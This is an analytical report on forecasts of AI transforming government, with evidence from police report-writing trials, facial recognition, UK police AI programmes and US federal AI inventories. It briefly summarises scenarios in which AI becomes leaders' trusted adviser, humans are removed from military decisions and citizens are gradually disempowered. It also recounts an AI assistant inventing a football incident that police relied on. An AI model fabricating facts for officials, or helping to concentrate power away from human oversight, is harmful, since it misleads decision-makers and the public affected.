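Most people who forecast rapid change by AI are experts on AI, but whether a legislature will change a law is a question about government. These forecasters give detailed dates for what AI systems will be able to do, but their claims about what governments will do with those systems are usually shorter, vaguer and more cautious.

### What forecasters expect of government

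The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In the scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that do AI research, so each generation helps build the next. During 2027, these systems overtake humans at every task. The forecasters called this pace roughly their median guess and thought progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

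Government changes much less evenly in *AI 2027*. In late 2026 the Pentagon starts to hire OpenBrain, but its bureaucracy and procurement process slow the work down. For much of 2027 most government employees underestimate the technology. By early 2028 an AI is a trusted adviser to most senior officials. Military commanders overcome their discomfort and take humans out of the loop, and the United States and China create special zones where AI plans production and the usual red tape does not apply. Yet new medicines still pass through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, faster than ever but at a pace the forecasters call "excruciatingly slow". In 2029 leaders and managers still go to work, but only as a charade. (These events come from the ending in which the race with China continues. The scenario has another in which the company slows down.)

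Even in this very fast scenario, ordinary agencies survive. Power shifts because senior officials rely on an AI's advice and because the new zones bypass the old rules. The scenario barely mentions the clerks in a benefits office. A forecaster who tried to measure the change by counting automated procedures would miss most of it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since revised their dates, first later and then earlier. Their main milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. In the scenario it arrives in March 2027, although the forecasters' own medians ranged from 2028 to 2030. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved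 to mid-2028 and Lifland made a similar shift. By then they were forecasting a slightly different milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. All these dates are for programming inside AI companies, not for changes in government.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to advance almost as quickly and says more about public services. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagined an AI that would get people everything the law entitles them to and help them comply with confusing tax or building rules. He called such ideas vague and perhaps unrealistically utopian, and was far less confident in them than in his predictions for biology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated a warning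 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The warning covers the whole economy, not government specifically.

By June 2026 the slowness of government had become Amodei's main subject. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that if current trends last another year or two, AI will probably amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Congress can take several years to act. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline in the United States or Europe, and Amodei expects a surge of AI-designed drugs to overwhelm the system unless governments reform it. His company sells AI, which is a reason for caution about his forecasts of what AI will do, but less of a reason to doubt his view that governments will lag behind.

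*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) is about government itself. Luukas Ilves is a former chief information officer of Estonia, and Manuel Kilian runs a government technology centre in Berlin. The first version, in May 2025, described how AI agents would change ten layers of public administration, and an expanded version in October had twelve (ComplexDiscovery, *The Agentic State*). The project's website claims that agentic AI will transform government faster than any earlier technology. The claim includes no deadline, threshold or named agency, so nobody could check it the way Colton checked police departments' plans for computers. Ilves and colleagues meant the first version to start a discussion, and it is fairer to read their work as a programme for reformers than as a forecast.

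In *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40% of British public employees' tasks and save about a fifth of their time. The institute used an AI model, GPT-4, to judge which tasks on a long list AI could help with, so the result is a fairly rough estimate of capability. A forecast would also need to account for how much of that time agencies will free and what they will do with it. If a caseworker saves an hour a day and spends it checking the AI's drafts, the estimate can be right and claimants will still wait as long as before.

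*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, concerns the state as a whole and gives no dates. States currently need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes. If AI takes over the work, a state needs its citizens less and may gradually respond to them less, even if elections continue and nobody planned the change. This resembles what this report calls slow reorganisation, except that it might take much less than decades.

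Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, expects the US federal government to fall further behind private companies in adopting AI because technical staff are scarce, procurement is convoluted, computer systems are old, and officials who try something new take a risk but gain little if it works. Vaintrob also warns that a crisis could then push agencies to adopt advanced AI hastily and with less testing. If so, several quiet years would be weak evidence against a sudden change later, much as a decade of computerised records in the Dutch traffic offices did not foreshadow the sudden change of 1990.

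### The argument in five premises

Pieced together from these works, the argument for fast transformation has five premises:

1. The capability of AI systems keeps rising.
2. Government agencies get access to the new systems quickly.
3. AI agents carry out whole procedures, so the habits of staff matter less.
4. Leaders and the law allow agencies to remove human steps.
5. Nothing reverses the change.

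The evidence for rising capability is strong. The length of task that the best models can finish doubles every few months, and Amodei points out that models which could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. This progress is less certain to carry over to government work. Gains are weaker on tasks where a computer cannot check the answer, such as deciding whether a claimant is too ill to work. Amodei replies that AI companies collect the tasks on which a model fails and train the next model on them, often fixing a weakness within months. That works best where somebody knows the right answer, and for a disputed disability claim the closest thing to a right answer may be a tribunal's decision many months later.

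Public institutions have sometimes gained access to AI sooner than forecasters expected. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, more than a year before the equivalent event in *AI 2027*. In *AI in government*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Lewis (2026) points out that AI is increasingly built into office software that governments have already authorised.

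But access is uneven and an agency can lose it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that a handful of large agencies account for most federal use. Companies also hold back some of their strongest models. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos Preview model, which is very good at finding security flaws, to only about 40 organisations. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's demands, the defence secretary declared the company a supply chain risk and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its Claude models. A federal judge blocked the designation, but an agency that had rebuilt its work around Claude would have spent weeks unsure whether it could keep using it.

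AI differs most from earlier technologies on the third premise. Shreveport's crime forecasts and Greenvale's W-System achieved little partly because people had to act on them and did not. An agent that reads a claim, asks the employer for missing payslips, decides and writes the letter leaves fewer people in a position to ignore it. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, argues that civil servants stabilise government because a president's order often has no real effect until it changes what they do. It adds that if AI replaced them widely, an executive could change the behaviour of the whole government at once. Robodebt is a small-scale precedent, since software took over the compliance officers' work and their habits no longer mattered.

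Most procedures, however, include steps that AI agents do not perform. Lewis gives the example of the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' retirement papers underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. An AI tool could extract the data from scanned files, but if someone still has to fetch each paper file by hand, retirees will wait almost as long as before.

Arithmetic shows how far this limits the gains. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the old one. In an invented example, a retirement claim takes 60 days and staff spend 12 of them reading files and entering data, so *p* is 0.2. An agent ten times faster than the staff cuts the wait to about 49 days, and an infinitely fast one cuts it to 48. Better models can hardly improve on that until someone shortens the other 48 days, when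 the claim is waiting for paper, signatures or another office. The premise is therefore much more plausible for a procedure that is already fully digital.

Of the premises, the fourth depends least on capability. Leaders have motives to remove human steps, including tight budgets, long queues and the wish for more direct control over their agencies. In *AI 2027*, generals remove them because they fear a rival will do so first. Governments can also change the law quickly once they decide to, as with Dutch traffic fines. But *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) finds that public bodies rely on separate compliance units and one-off approvals, which suit a system that stays the same after approval. Agents that act all day across several departments need continuous supervision, and few officials will want to approve removing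 human checks before a replacement exists.

A process can also keep a human step that no longer affects the outcome. An official who approves 400 AI decisions a day would be much like the Dutch grant officials who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. So even where a law requires human approval, which formally contradicts the fourth premise, the premise may hold in practice.

Michigan's automatic fraud decisions, Robodebt, and predictive policing in Chicago and Los Angeles all ended. Advanced AI might be harder to remove. If an agency dismisses its caseworkers and the people who trained them, it may be unable to return to human casework even after a court orders it to, and another supplier's AI may be the only practical replacement. Robodebt did not create this dependence, but automating a whole benefits system could.

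Small doubts about each premise add up. If a forecaster gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is only 33%. That is the chance of transformation by this route, and there are others, such as a government setting up a new agency instead of changing an old one.

### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions can keep control of AI, and that its effects will spread over decades. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

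Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both of these from the spread of products through organisations. Each stage has its own speed limits. Test scores tend to exaggerate how close AI is to doing a job, since a bar exam, for example, covers only a small part of a lawyer's work. Where mistakes can seriously hurt people, organisations have good reasons to test a system slowly, and regulators have good reasons to require it. Organisations also have to rearrange their work before they gain much. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saw little benefit at first. The large gains came almost 40 years later, after they had redesigned buildings, production lines and jobs around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep specifying and supervising what AI does, and expect that work to grow.

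The argument seems to apply to public bodies at least as well as to factories, because wrong decisions about benefits or arrests do serious harm and agencies face little competition. Police radio also took about four decades to shift authority.

Lewis makes a similar case for government, and thinks an agency's operating model, the way it organises people and decisions, matters more than its tools. Several offices must approve the same thing. Outside contractors do most federal IT work, so they often define the problem as well as the solution. Budget rules often prevent agencies from keeping what they save, so they have little reason to save. Lewis recommends small teams of people with different specialisms that define the problem first, then choose a tool and keep improving the result. Lewis expects agencies that skip this to end up automating processes that already work badly, which would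 only make them run faster.

Lewis also disputes that AI will soon be capable enough for officials to feed everything into it and name the outcome they want. Somebody would have to decide what "everything" covers, then get secure access to hundreds of thousands of data sources and systems with different owners and legal limits. Lewis regards these as problems of large organisations, which a cleverer AI does not solve. An agent can act only within the permissions people give it.

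People who expect fast change dispute the comparison with electricity. An electric motor could not help to redesign the factory, but an AI agent can map a procedure, draft a new one and write the software for it. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) adds that agents can coordinate an existing workflow without a complete redesign first. This would shorten the technical part of the delay, but it would do less about the political obstacles that defeated the American referral systems of the 1970s.

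Amodei accepts that adoption will take years in some places but writes that "diffusion effects merely buy us time". He argues that if established companies are slow, start-ups will help them adopt AI or take their customers. Public bodies are largely protected from this pressure, since a start-up cannot take over state pensions from a slow pensions office. The closest equivalent is a government creating a new body, as the Netherlands did when it gave the collection of traffic fines to a new agency.

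Part of Lewis's case is also out of date. In January 2026 Lewis wrote that public debate focused on capabilities that available systems did not yet have. Agents have since become able to finish tasks that would take a skilled person about a week. Lewis's points about permissions, paper and contractors, which do not depend on how good the models are, have held up much better.

Neither side pays much attention to change that starts with the public. Lewis suggests an assistant that would help people apply to several agencies after a disaster, reusing their information and tracking each application. The agencies would not have to modernise all their systems. Amodei's idea of an AI that secures people's entitlements is similar. Both present this as a convenience, but conveniences can change what an institution does. The telephone made it easier to call the police, and callers came to determine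 much of what patrol officers do. If millions of claimants had agents that filed complete applications and appealed every refusal, a benefits office would face a very different workload even if it had adopted no AI itself.

The AI Futures Project and the two Princeton computer scientists later looked for points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk magazine published in November 2025. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds a much stronger general system, and that such a system would not behave like one if it came soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether and when that system will arrive. For a five-year forecast about a benefits office, this makes the first premise more important than the historical comparisons suggest, but the other premises still have to hold.

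### How good the forecasts have been

Forecasts of AI capability have erred in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timelines behind *AI 2027* and was more sceptical than its partners, has tracked how the forecasts changed. Kokotajlo moved his forecast date later during 2025, partly because progress was slightly slower than he had expected. By April 2026, the length of tasks AI could finish was doubling every 4 months instead of the 5.5 he and Lifland had assumed, and the latest coding agents had impressed both of them. Each moved his date about a year and a half earlier.

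So even people who expect very fast progress can underestimate it. The revisions also suggest that such dates are rough. A forecaster who uses one to make a prediction about a benefits office should allow for an error of a year or two before adding any of the office's own delays.

FutureSearch also compared the scenario with events after one year. Its forecaster thought many details looked uncomfortably close to what had happened, including the Pentagon contracts and a leading model's skill at hacking, but added that a story is hard to score because nobody can count how many details were right. FutureSearch moved its median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. One of its reasons for expecting a later date is government friction, meaning governments getting in the way of AI companies. This does not measure how quickly governments will use AI themselves.

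Some surveys ask public agencies directly about their plans. The World Economic Forum's report, produced in partnership with the consulting firm Capgemini, cites a Capgemini survey of 350 public-sector organisations around the world, in which 90% planned to "explore or deploy" agentic AI within two to three years. "Explore" could mean as little as holding a workshop, and Capgemini sells this kind of work. Agencies may also fall short of their plans, as did the American police departments that Colton surveyed, which achieved only half the growth in computer use that they had predicted. The World Economic Forum's report also quotes a projection by Gartner, a research firm, that organisations will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. That figure is not specific to government, and a cancelled project may be replaced by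 a better one.

The World Economic Forum and Capgemini also rated 70 common government functions and judged that half have significant potential for agents and manageable complexity. Like the Tony Blair Institute's estimate, this is a judgement about what would be suitable. Neither the plans nor the ratings give a probability. A more useful survey would ask officials, lawyers and AI researchers how likely it is that, by the end of 2031, software will decide at least half of a named agency's new claims without a person, and would publish each group's median answer.

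### The wrong date

Readers most often misread these forecasts by treating the date when AI becomes capable of a job as the date when institutions will use it. For example, a reader might see a forecast that AI may replace the software engineers at a leading company by mid-2028 and conclude that it will replace caseworkers at about the same time. But the company owns the model, employs the people it would replace, can check much of the code automatically and needs no new law. A benefits office may have none of these advantages.

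If the mid-2028 date is right, a forecast for the end of 2031 allows three and a half years for somebody to build a suitable product, and for the agency to buy it, get legal authority, rearrange the work and defend the system in its first court case. That could be enough for income checks that already use digital records under a law that allows automatic decisions. Robodebt took less time, although it went ahead without legal authority. Three and a half years is probably not enough for disability assessments if the legislature must first spend several years rewriting the law.

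The capability date can also be too late for some tasks. Current models can already do much of the work of reading payslips, finding missing documents and drafting letters, which does not require an AI that can replace the best engineers. A forecaster should not wait for 2028 to expect change in these tasks, because the remaining obstacles are contracts, records, laws and managers.

The reverse mistake is to judge AI progress by how much one's own office has changed. A caseworker whose job has not changed since 2023 may reasonably conclude that the office is slow to change, but has learned very little about what the next model can do.

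## Measuring AI in police forces today

Police forces have been buying tools built on large language models since 2024, so enough time has passed to check some of the early promises about them. It is harder to find out how many forces use such tools.

The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) reports that 83% of the American agencies at an April 2026 meeting had formally deployed at least one AI tool, and that 44% had given nobody any training in AI. Thirteen agencies attended by invitation, most of them from the West Coast, and Microsoft helped pay for the meeting. The 83% can't be a share of 13 agencies, because 10 agencies would be 77% and 11 would be 85%. Both figures match 18 responses, so the institute probably counted people instead of agencies, and an agency that sent three people would have counted three times.

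England and Wales have a better count. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) reports that researchers at six universities spent a year mapping AI in the criminal justice system and found 70 tools, of which 27 were live and about 34 were in trials or pilots. A tool that ten detectives are trying out counts the same as one that every force relies on. According to Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, 41 of the 70 can analyse material, 28 can generate text or other content, and 19 can combine sources to add information or make predictions. Some tools do more than one of these.

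### From body camera to police report

Researchers have tested report writing more thoroughly than most other police uses of generative AI. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and many body cameras, announced a report-writing product called Draft One in spring 2024. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and the officer enters a few facts, such as the type of crime, its severity and whether anyone was arrested. The software sends all this, along with Axon's instructions, to a language model, which was GPT-4 at the time of the study. The model returns a narrative in a standard order, covering the background, the officer's actions, the suspect's reaction and the grounds for suspicion.

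The officer then has to check the draft. Axios (2025) reports that drafts contain blanks that officers must complete or delete, and Axon says it also inserts deliberate errors for them to find. Before submitting the report, the officer edits it, acknowledges that AI drafted it and confirms under oath that it is accurate. Draft One works from audio, so it misses anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned. Trainers in Manchester, New Hampshire, therefore taught officers to describe aloud what they were doing and seeing, which slightly changes their work on the street as well as at the desk.

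The first randomised trial took place in 2024 in Manchester, a city of about 115,000 people. Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to write reports with the AI tool Draft One and 43 to write them as usual. The department's records system logged the minutes from opening to submission for 755 reports. The officers assigned to Draft One were not significantly faster.

The trial's main analysis is too imprecise to show whether AI saves time. Officers with AI took about 30 minutes less per report than the others, who averaged 111 minutes, but the margin of error runs from 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower. The researchers had planned for report times with a standard deviation of 47 minutes, but it was over 500, probably because some officers left reports open for hours or days. The supplementary analyses are more informative. Without the longest 5% of reports, officers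 with AI took about 3 minutes longer than the others, who averaged 47 minutes, with a margin of error from 4 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower. Axon's press release had quoted an officer who said that writing time fell by 82%, which would be about 39 of those 47 minutes. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant saving.

Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many officers already used templates for common incidents, so a draft with blanks to fill in was not very different. The narrative is also only part of a report, and Draft One left officers to make the separate entries for every victim, witness, suspect and piece of property. The same limit applies to the retirement claims that wait for paper files.

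Other results are similar. Anchorage's police tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. The deputy chief had hoped for significant time savings but did not find them (Alaska Public Media, 2024). According to the EFF, an American digital rights group, the time officers spent reviewing drafts reduced the gain. A blog post by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, quotes Ian Adams, who led the Manchester trial, on the later research. A 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, and Adams knew of no independent evaluation that supported the vendors' claims.

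The favourable figures come from vendors and from departments that use the product. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, says that police reports in Fort Collins, Colorado, took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, and that officers in Campbell, California, thought it had saved them about 50 hours in a month. Fort Collins may have measured only the narrative, or its officers may have used the tool mainly for simple incidents. Axon (2025) says, based on a survey of users, that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes over more than 100,000 reports. That comes to about 22 minutes a report, almost as long as officers in Fort Collins took to write one without AI. Departments with longer reports could save that much, but surveys are a poor way to measure this. Adams says in *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of the justice podcast Just Science, that about half the officers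 in Manchester who had used Draft One said it saved them time.

The trial tested a model from 2024, and a better one may need less correction. An agent that could also fill in the entries for people and property would remove the obstacle Adams and colleagues think mattered most. British forces already use simpler, rule-based automation to copy data from crime reports into police databases. So the evidence against time savings is strong for the product Manchester tested, but weaker for products forces might buy in 2028.

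### Whether the reports are any good

Axon also claims that AI drafting improves quality. It commissioned 24 reviewers, who each rated ten narratives without knowing which ones AI had drafted. According to Adams and colleagues, Axon reported that the AI-drafted narratives had better terminology and coherence, and similar completeness and objectivity.

A later independent test, described by the ACLU, was less favourable. Researchers gave 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 officers of sergeant's rank or above, who had approved reports for an average of 22 years. The officers could not tell which reports involved AI. They rated the AI reports no better overall and significantly less accurate, a drop from about the 50th to the 36th percentile. But they judged how accurate the reports seemed, and accuracy was one of five qualities they rated. If the five ratings were independent,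 there would be roughly a 23% chance of at least one significant difference even if AI had no effect. The result gives reason to doubt the claims of higher quality, but it does not prove that AI reports contain more mistakes.

AI-drafted reports could also cause less visible problems months later, in court. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident and influences decisions about detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. Adams, a former police officer, argues on the podcast that writing is a way of thinking, and that officers will remember less about an incident if they only review a draft. He suggests that they write notes or an outline first and let the software shape those. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, worries that an officer will say under cross-examination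 that the AI wrote the report. Neither Adams nor Quinn cites a case where this has happened.

Prosecutors can also block a change that police have accepted. Quinn says some have refused to take cases with AI-written reports to court, while others want police to disclose the use of AI at the start. California's SB 524 requires a label on every page of an AI-generated report, according to the blog Fluent Nonsense. Labels would help defendants, and they would also let forecasters count the reports that involve AI instead of the departments that have bought it. They would not show how much of a draft the officer had changed.

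### Faces, files and phone calls

**Live facial recognition** has grown quickly in England and Wales. A camera, often mounted on a van, scans the faces of people walking past, and software compares them with a watchlist. If a match is close enough, an officer looks at it and decides what to do. Police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. They sent out the vans at least 256 times, up from 63 the year before. Around autumn 2025, PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition* counted at least seven forces using it. Statewatch's 2026 list names 14 of the 43 forces, including Cambridgeshire, which had borrowed its vans from Bedfordshire. Every force uses the older technique of searching stored images for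 a suspect's face, according to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition*.

Officers have always looked out for wanted people, but using facial recognition to check everyone who walks down a street is a new task. The officer still chooses whether to stop someone, but the person who sets the software's threshold now determines which faces the officer considers. Most forces set it at 0.64. Essex and Suffolk use a different algorithm at 0.55, and Suffolk's policy allows an officer in charge to go lower, for instance after a terrorist attack. The Home Office told PoliticsHome that it keeps no record of these settings. Essex reports one false match and Suffolk none, but Suffolk had used the cameras only twice.

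In **searching digital evidence**, AI at first speeds up a task police already do. The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* says that AI reviewed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in three hours, which led to an early guilty plea. The government chose this example to launch a programme, and it does not show what the software missed. But as in Milan, the software gives staff something they already want, in this case the relevant minutes of footage.

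In a criminal case, police must review the material they hold and identify anything that might help the defence. The UK government's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced an overhaul of guidance dating from 1996, so that officers can use AI to review and summarise evidence. As with Dutch traffic fines, the new guidance could matter more than the software alone. If detectives read only what the software selects, its selection will partly determine what the defence sees.

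*Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (Computer Weekly, July 2026) described tools under development with the American company Palantir that would let investigators use AI to analyse mobile phone data. In September, however, *Revealed* (Amin, 2026) reported that five forces in the East Midlands were leaving a Palantir pilot because the regional unit running it had decided not to continue.

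**Sorting phone calls** could shift more power than either of these. The British government is paying for AI that transcribes calls and sends non-emergency ones to the right service, but it does not currently support using AI to answer 999 emergency calls. Detroit's desk lieutenants once had the power to refuse callers. Software that tells callers their problem is not a police matter would restore that power and give it to whoever writes the rules. We cannot tell from a budget announcement whether staff will be able to overrule the software.

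**Reviewing body-camera recordings** has the most encouraging evidence. Supervisors typically watch less than 1% of footage, and usually only after a complaint. Fluent Nonsense describes Truleo, a product that checks the audio of every encounter for professionalism and compliance with procedure. The Jeff-alytics Podcast recommends a 2026 paper in *Criminology* by Adams, McLean and Alpert, who ran pre-registered experiments in two large American agencies and found that AI improved police behaviour. Adams also led the trial that embarrassed Axon, so he is not an uncritical supporter of police AI. Reviewing every encounter is a new task that gives supervisors information about officers they never had before, and if the result holds elsewhere, it is a change in service.

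### An invented football match

The best-known AI error in British policing involved a general-purpose assistant rather than specialist police software. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police advised that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham, and the local safety group barred them. The force's evidence included a claim of trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the mistake came from an ordinary web search, but corrected this in January 2026 and said it came from Microsoft Copilot. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

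The invented match was one of several faults in the force's evidence, so the ban can't be blamed on Copilot alone. But the case shows how an AI error can influence a decision even when nobody has adopted AI for that decision. An officer looked something up, and the answer went into a document that other people trusted. The Northumbria study found that the "human in the loop", the person meant to check an AI system's output, often exists in name only. It also warns that people may stop checking a tool once it is nearly always right, which makes its rare errors harder to catch.

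Individual misconduct is a separate problem. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) reports that a Derbyshire officer is off frontline duties during an investigation into the allegation, which is unproven.

### Britain's police AI centre

The British government launched a national centre, PoliceAI, on 10 June 2026, with a budget of £75 million over three years according to the launch announcement. In January, the headline of Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) had attached £115 million to the centre. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains that the £115 million covers several projects, including the centre and 40 more live facial recognition units. Another £26 million for a national facial recognition system brings the total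 to £141 million. If PoliceAI divided its whole budget equally among the 43 forces, each would get about £580,000 a year.

The centre will test products, advise forces and help them buy and set up tools. In its first year it is to run pilots in up to ten forces to help officers sort, summarise and disclose digital evidence. The government wants every force to have the results in 2027. The centre also has to set rules for using Copilot. Chief constables will still decide what to use, and the centre will not run AI systems for daily police work.

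The government projects that the programme will free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers, and that AI tools for redacting (blanking out) parts of recordings could save a million hours a year if all forces used them. These projections assume that forces will adopt the tools, that the tools will save as much time as expected, and that commanders will move the freed time to other police work. Manchester's result casts doubt on the second assumption for one product. Parliament is interested in all three. In the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), MPs asked on 25 November whether police technology is delivering its intended benefits, and the chair noted that mistakes can be very expensive.

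PoliceAI also promised a public register of the tools that forces use, with a first version by autumn 2026. The register would be more useful than a list of purchases if it covered how often staff use each tool and for what. The National Policing Institute says that the United States has no equivalent centre.

### Licences bought and work changed

Set against Colton's four levels, the evidence looks like this:

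| Use | Does it work? | Better information? | Better service? | Shift in power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports | It runs, but two departments found no significant time saved | Doubtful, and possibly less accurate | None shown | Little, since the officer still signs |
| Live facial recognition | Yes, and it is spreading | Yes, on the whereabouts of wanted people | Arrests, by police accounts | Some, to whoever sets the threshold and watchlist |
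| Searching digital evidence | Yes, in the government's examples | Much faster | One early guilty plea | Possible, if nobody reads the rest |
| Sorting non-emergency calls | Early | Better records of calls | Unknown | Potentially large |
| Reviewing body-camera audio | Yes | Yes, on every encounter | Better officer behaviour in one set of experiments | Some, to supervisors |

Colton's first level requires a technology to meet its buyer's objectives, so report drafting has not reached even that level in a department that bought it to save time. Facial recognition has gone further, but most police work does not involve scanning faces in a street, so the rapid growth in the number of faces scanned overstates how much policing has changed.

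Independent evidence is scarcest on how AI affects service. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, reviewed 45 AI tools in British civil, family and administrative justice and found no study of the effects on people whose cases AI had helped to handle. Evaluators mostly asked staff whether they had saved time. The review did not cover criminal justice, though Sargeant thinks the same weaknesses exist there.

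The usual error in measuring police use of AI is to treat licences bought as evidence that work has changed. Suppose a force buys 1,000 licences for a report-writing tool, 600 officers try it, and 300 still use it for most of their reports a year later. If those 300 save no time, the force has a 100% adoption rate in its annual report but no more hours on patrol than before. These numbers are invented, but each drop is plausible.

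Counting licences can also miss changes. Participants at the National Policing Institute's meeting said officers were using AI on personal devices without permission. A deputy at the San Diego County Sheriff's Office built a jail interview transcription system in two weekends, so no vendor would list the office as a customer for it. The office expects to run the system for under $100,000 a year.

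After a trial in which Draft One saved no significant time, Manchester's police were using another AI tool, Police Narrative, to help officers write reports, according to Manchester Ink Link's *Manchester Police testing new AI software as possible time-saver for officers*. The second tool may be better, or officers may like having a draft to start from. A list of police forces using AI would include Manchester in either case.

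## Measuring AI in civil and military administration today

Britain has promised a public register of the AI tools its police use. American civilian agencies already publish similar lists of how they use AI, called use-case inventories, which the US government has required them to compile since 2020. Brookings compared the inventories for 2023 to 2025 and found that the number of listed uses rose from 710 to more than 3,600, with a 69% increase in the last year. The number of agencies reporting rose from 21 to 41.

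Agencies that joined late account for little of the latest rise in reported AI uses. Thirteen agencies with more than 15,000 employees each went from an average of 114 uses in 2024 to 211 in 2025, which accounts for about 85% of that year's increase. Clearer instructions on what to report probably explain part of the increase, though Brookings thinks real use has grown as well.

### What an inventory counts

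Each entry counts as one use, whether it is a chatbot open to a whole department or a tool for a single laboratory. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R, while others left them out. Some listed the same tool once for each office that had it.

Many entries also lack a permanent identifier, so Brookings had to match uses between 2024 and 2025 by comparing agencies and names, and could match only a little over 1,000. This makes it hard to find out how many 2024 pilots had become working systems a year later, the figure a forecaster would most like to have. Among the 2025 uses with a recorded status, nearly 60% were still pilots or at an earlier stage. If the uses without a recorded status are similar, agencies had roughly 1,500 AI systems in ordinary use.

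The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, reported about 33 uses of AI, 17 of which help to process benefits or serve the public. It is not clear from the count whether software decides any claims.

Agencies must also flag the uses that could seriously affect people, and the definition of these uses has changed. The Biden administration asked for uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes for people's rights or safety. The Trump administration asks for "high-impact" uses, whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. An agency might now leave out a system by arguing that an official's judgement is the real basis, even if officials nearly always accept the system's recommendations, as Dutch grant officials once did. The number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, but 32 of the uses that Brookings could match lost their flag, including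 nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not count a use as high-impact if its output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, did count such uses.

Agencies must describe how they test and monitor each high-impact use and how people can appeal. Some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. An agency may have run a test that it did not report, but outsiders cannot check. Michigan's false fraud accusations show what can happen when appeals do not work.

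The inventories leave out the Defense Department, some intelligence agencies, all national security and research uses, and whatever AI the Department of Government Efficiency deployed.

### Forced speed under DOGE

The Trump administration launched the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in early 2025 to reduce waste and fraud using "modern technology", and explicitly linked AI to cuts in the federal workforce. DOGE should be a good test of how quickly leaders can force institutions to adopt AI, because its leaders wanted to remove human steps, which is one of the conditions for fast transformation.

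The cuts are much easier to document than the automation, and some of them fell on the people who build government software. The government closed 18F, which built digital services for other agencies. The US Digital Service became the US DOGE Service and lost staff. The Biden administration had planned to hire about 750 AI specialists and related staff by September 2025. Many of those who had arrived were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss, although Brookings could not establish how many left. In 2024, agencies advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI. From the start of 2025 to spring 2026, they advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, though the two figures may not cover quite the same jobs. A DOGE official also complained that the government had too little technical talent, and the administration has since announced a US Tech Force,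 which will hire people from industry for two years.

Brookings thinks that linking AI to job cuts may also make the remaining staff more reluctant to use it. That would fit the research on technological frames, since staff may come to see AI as a way to replace them.

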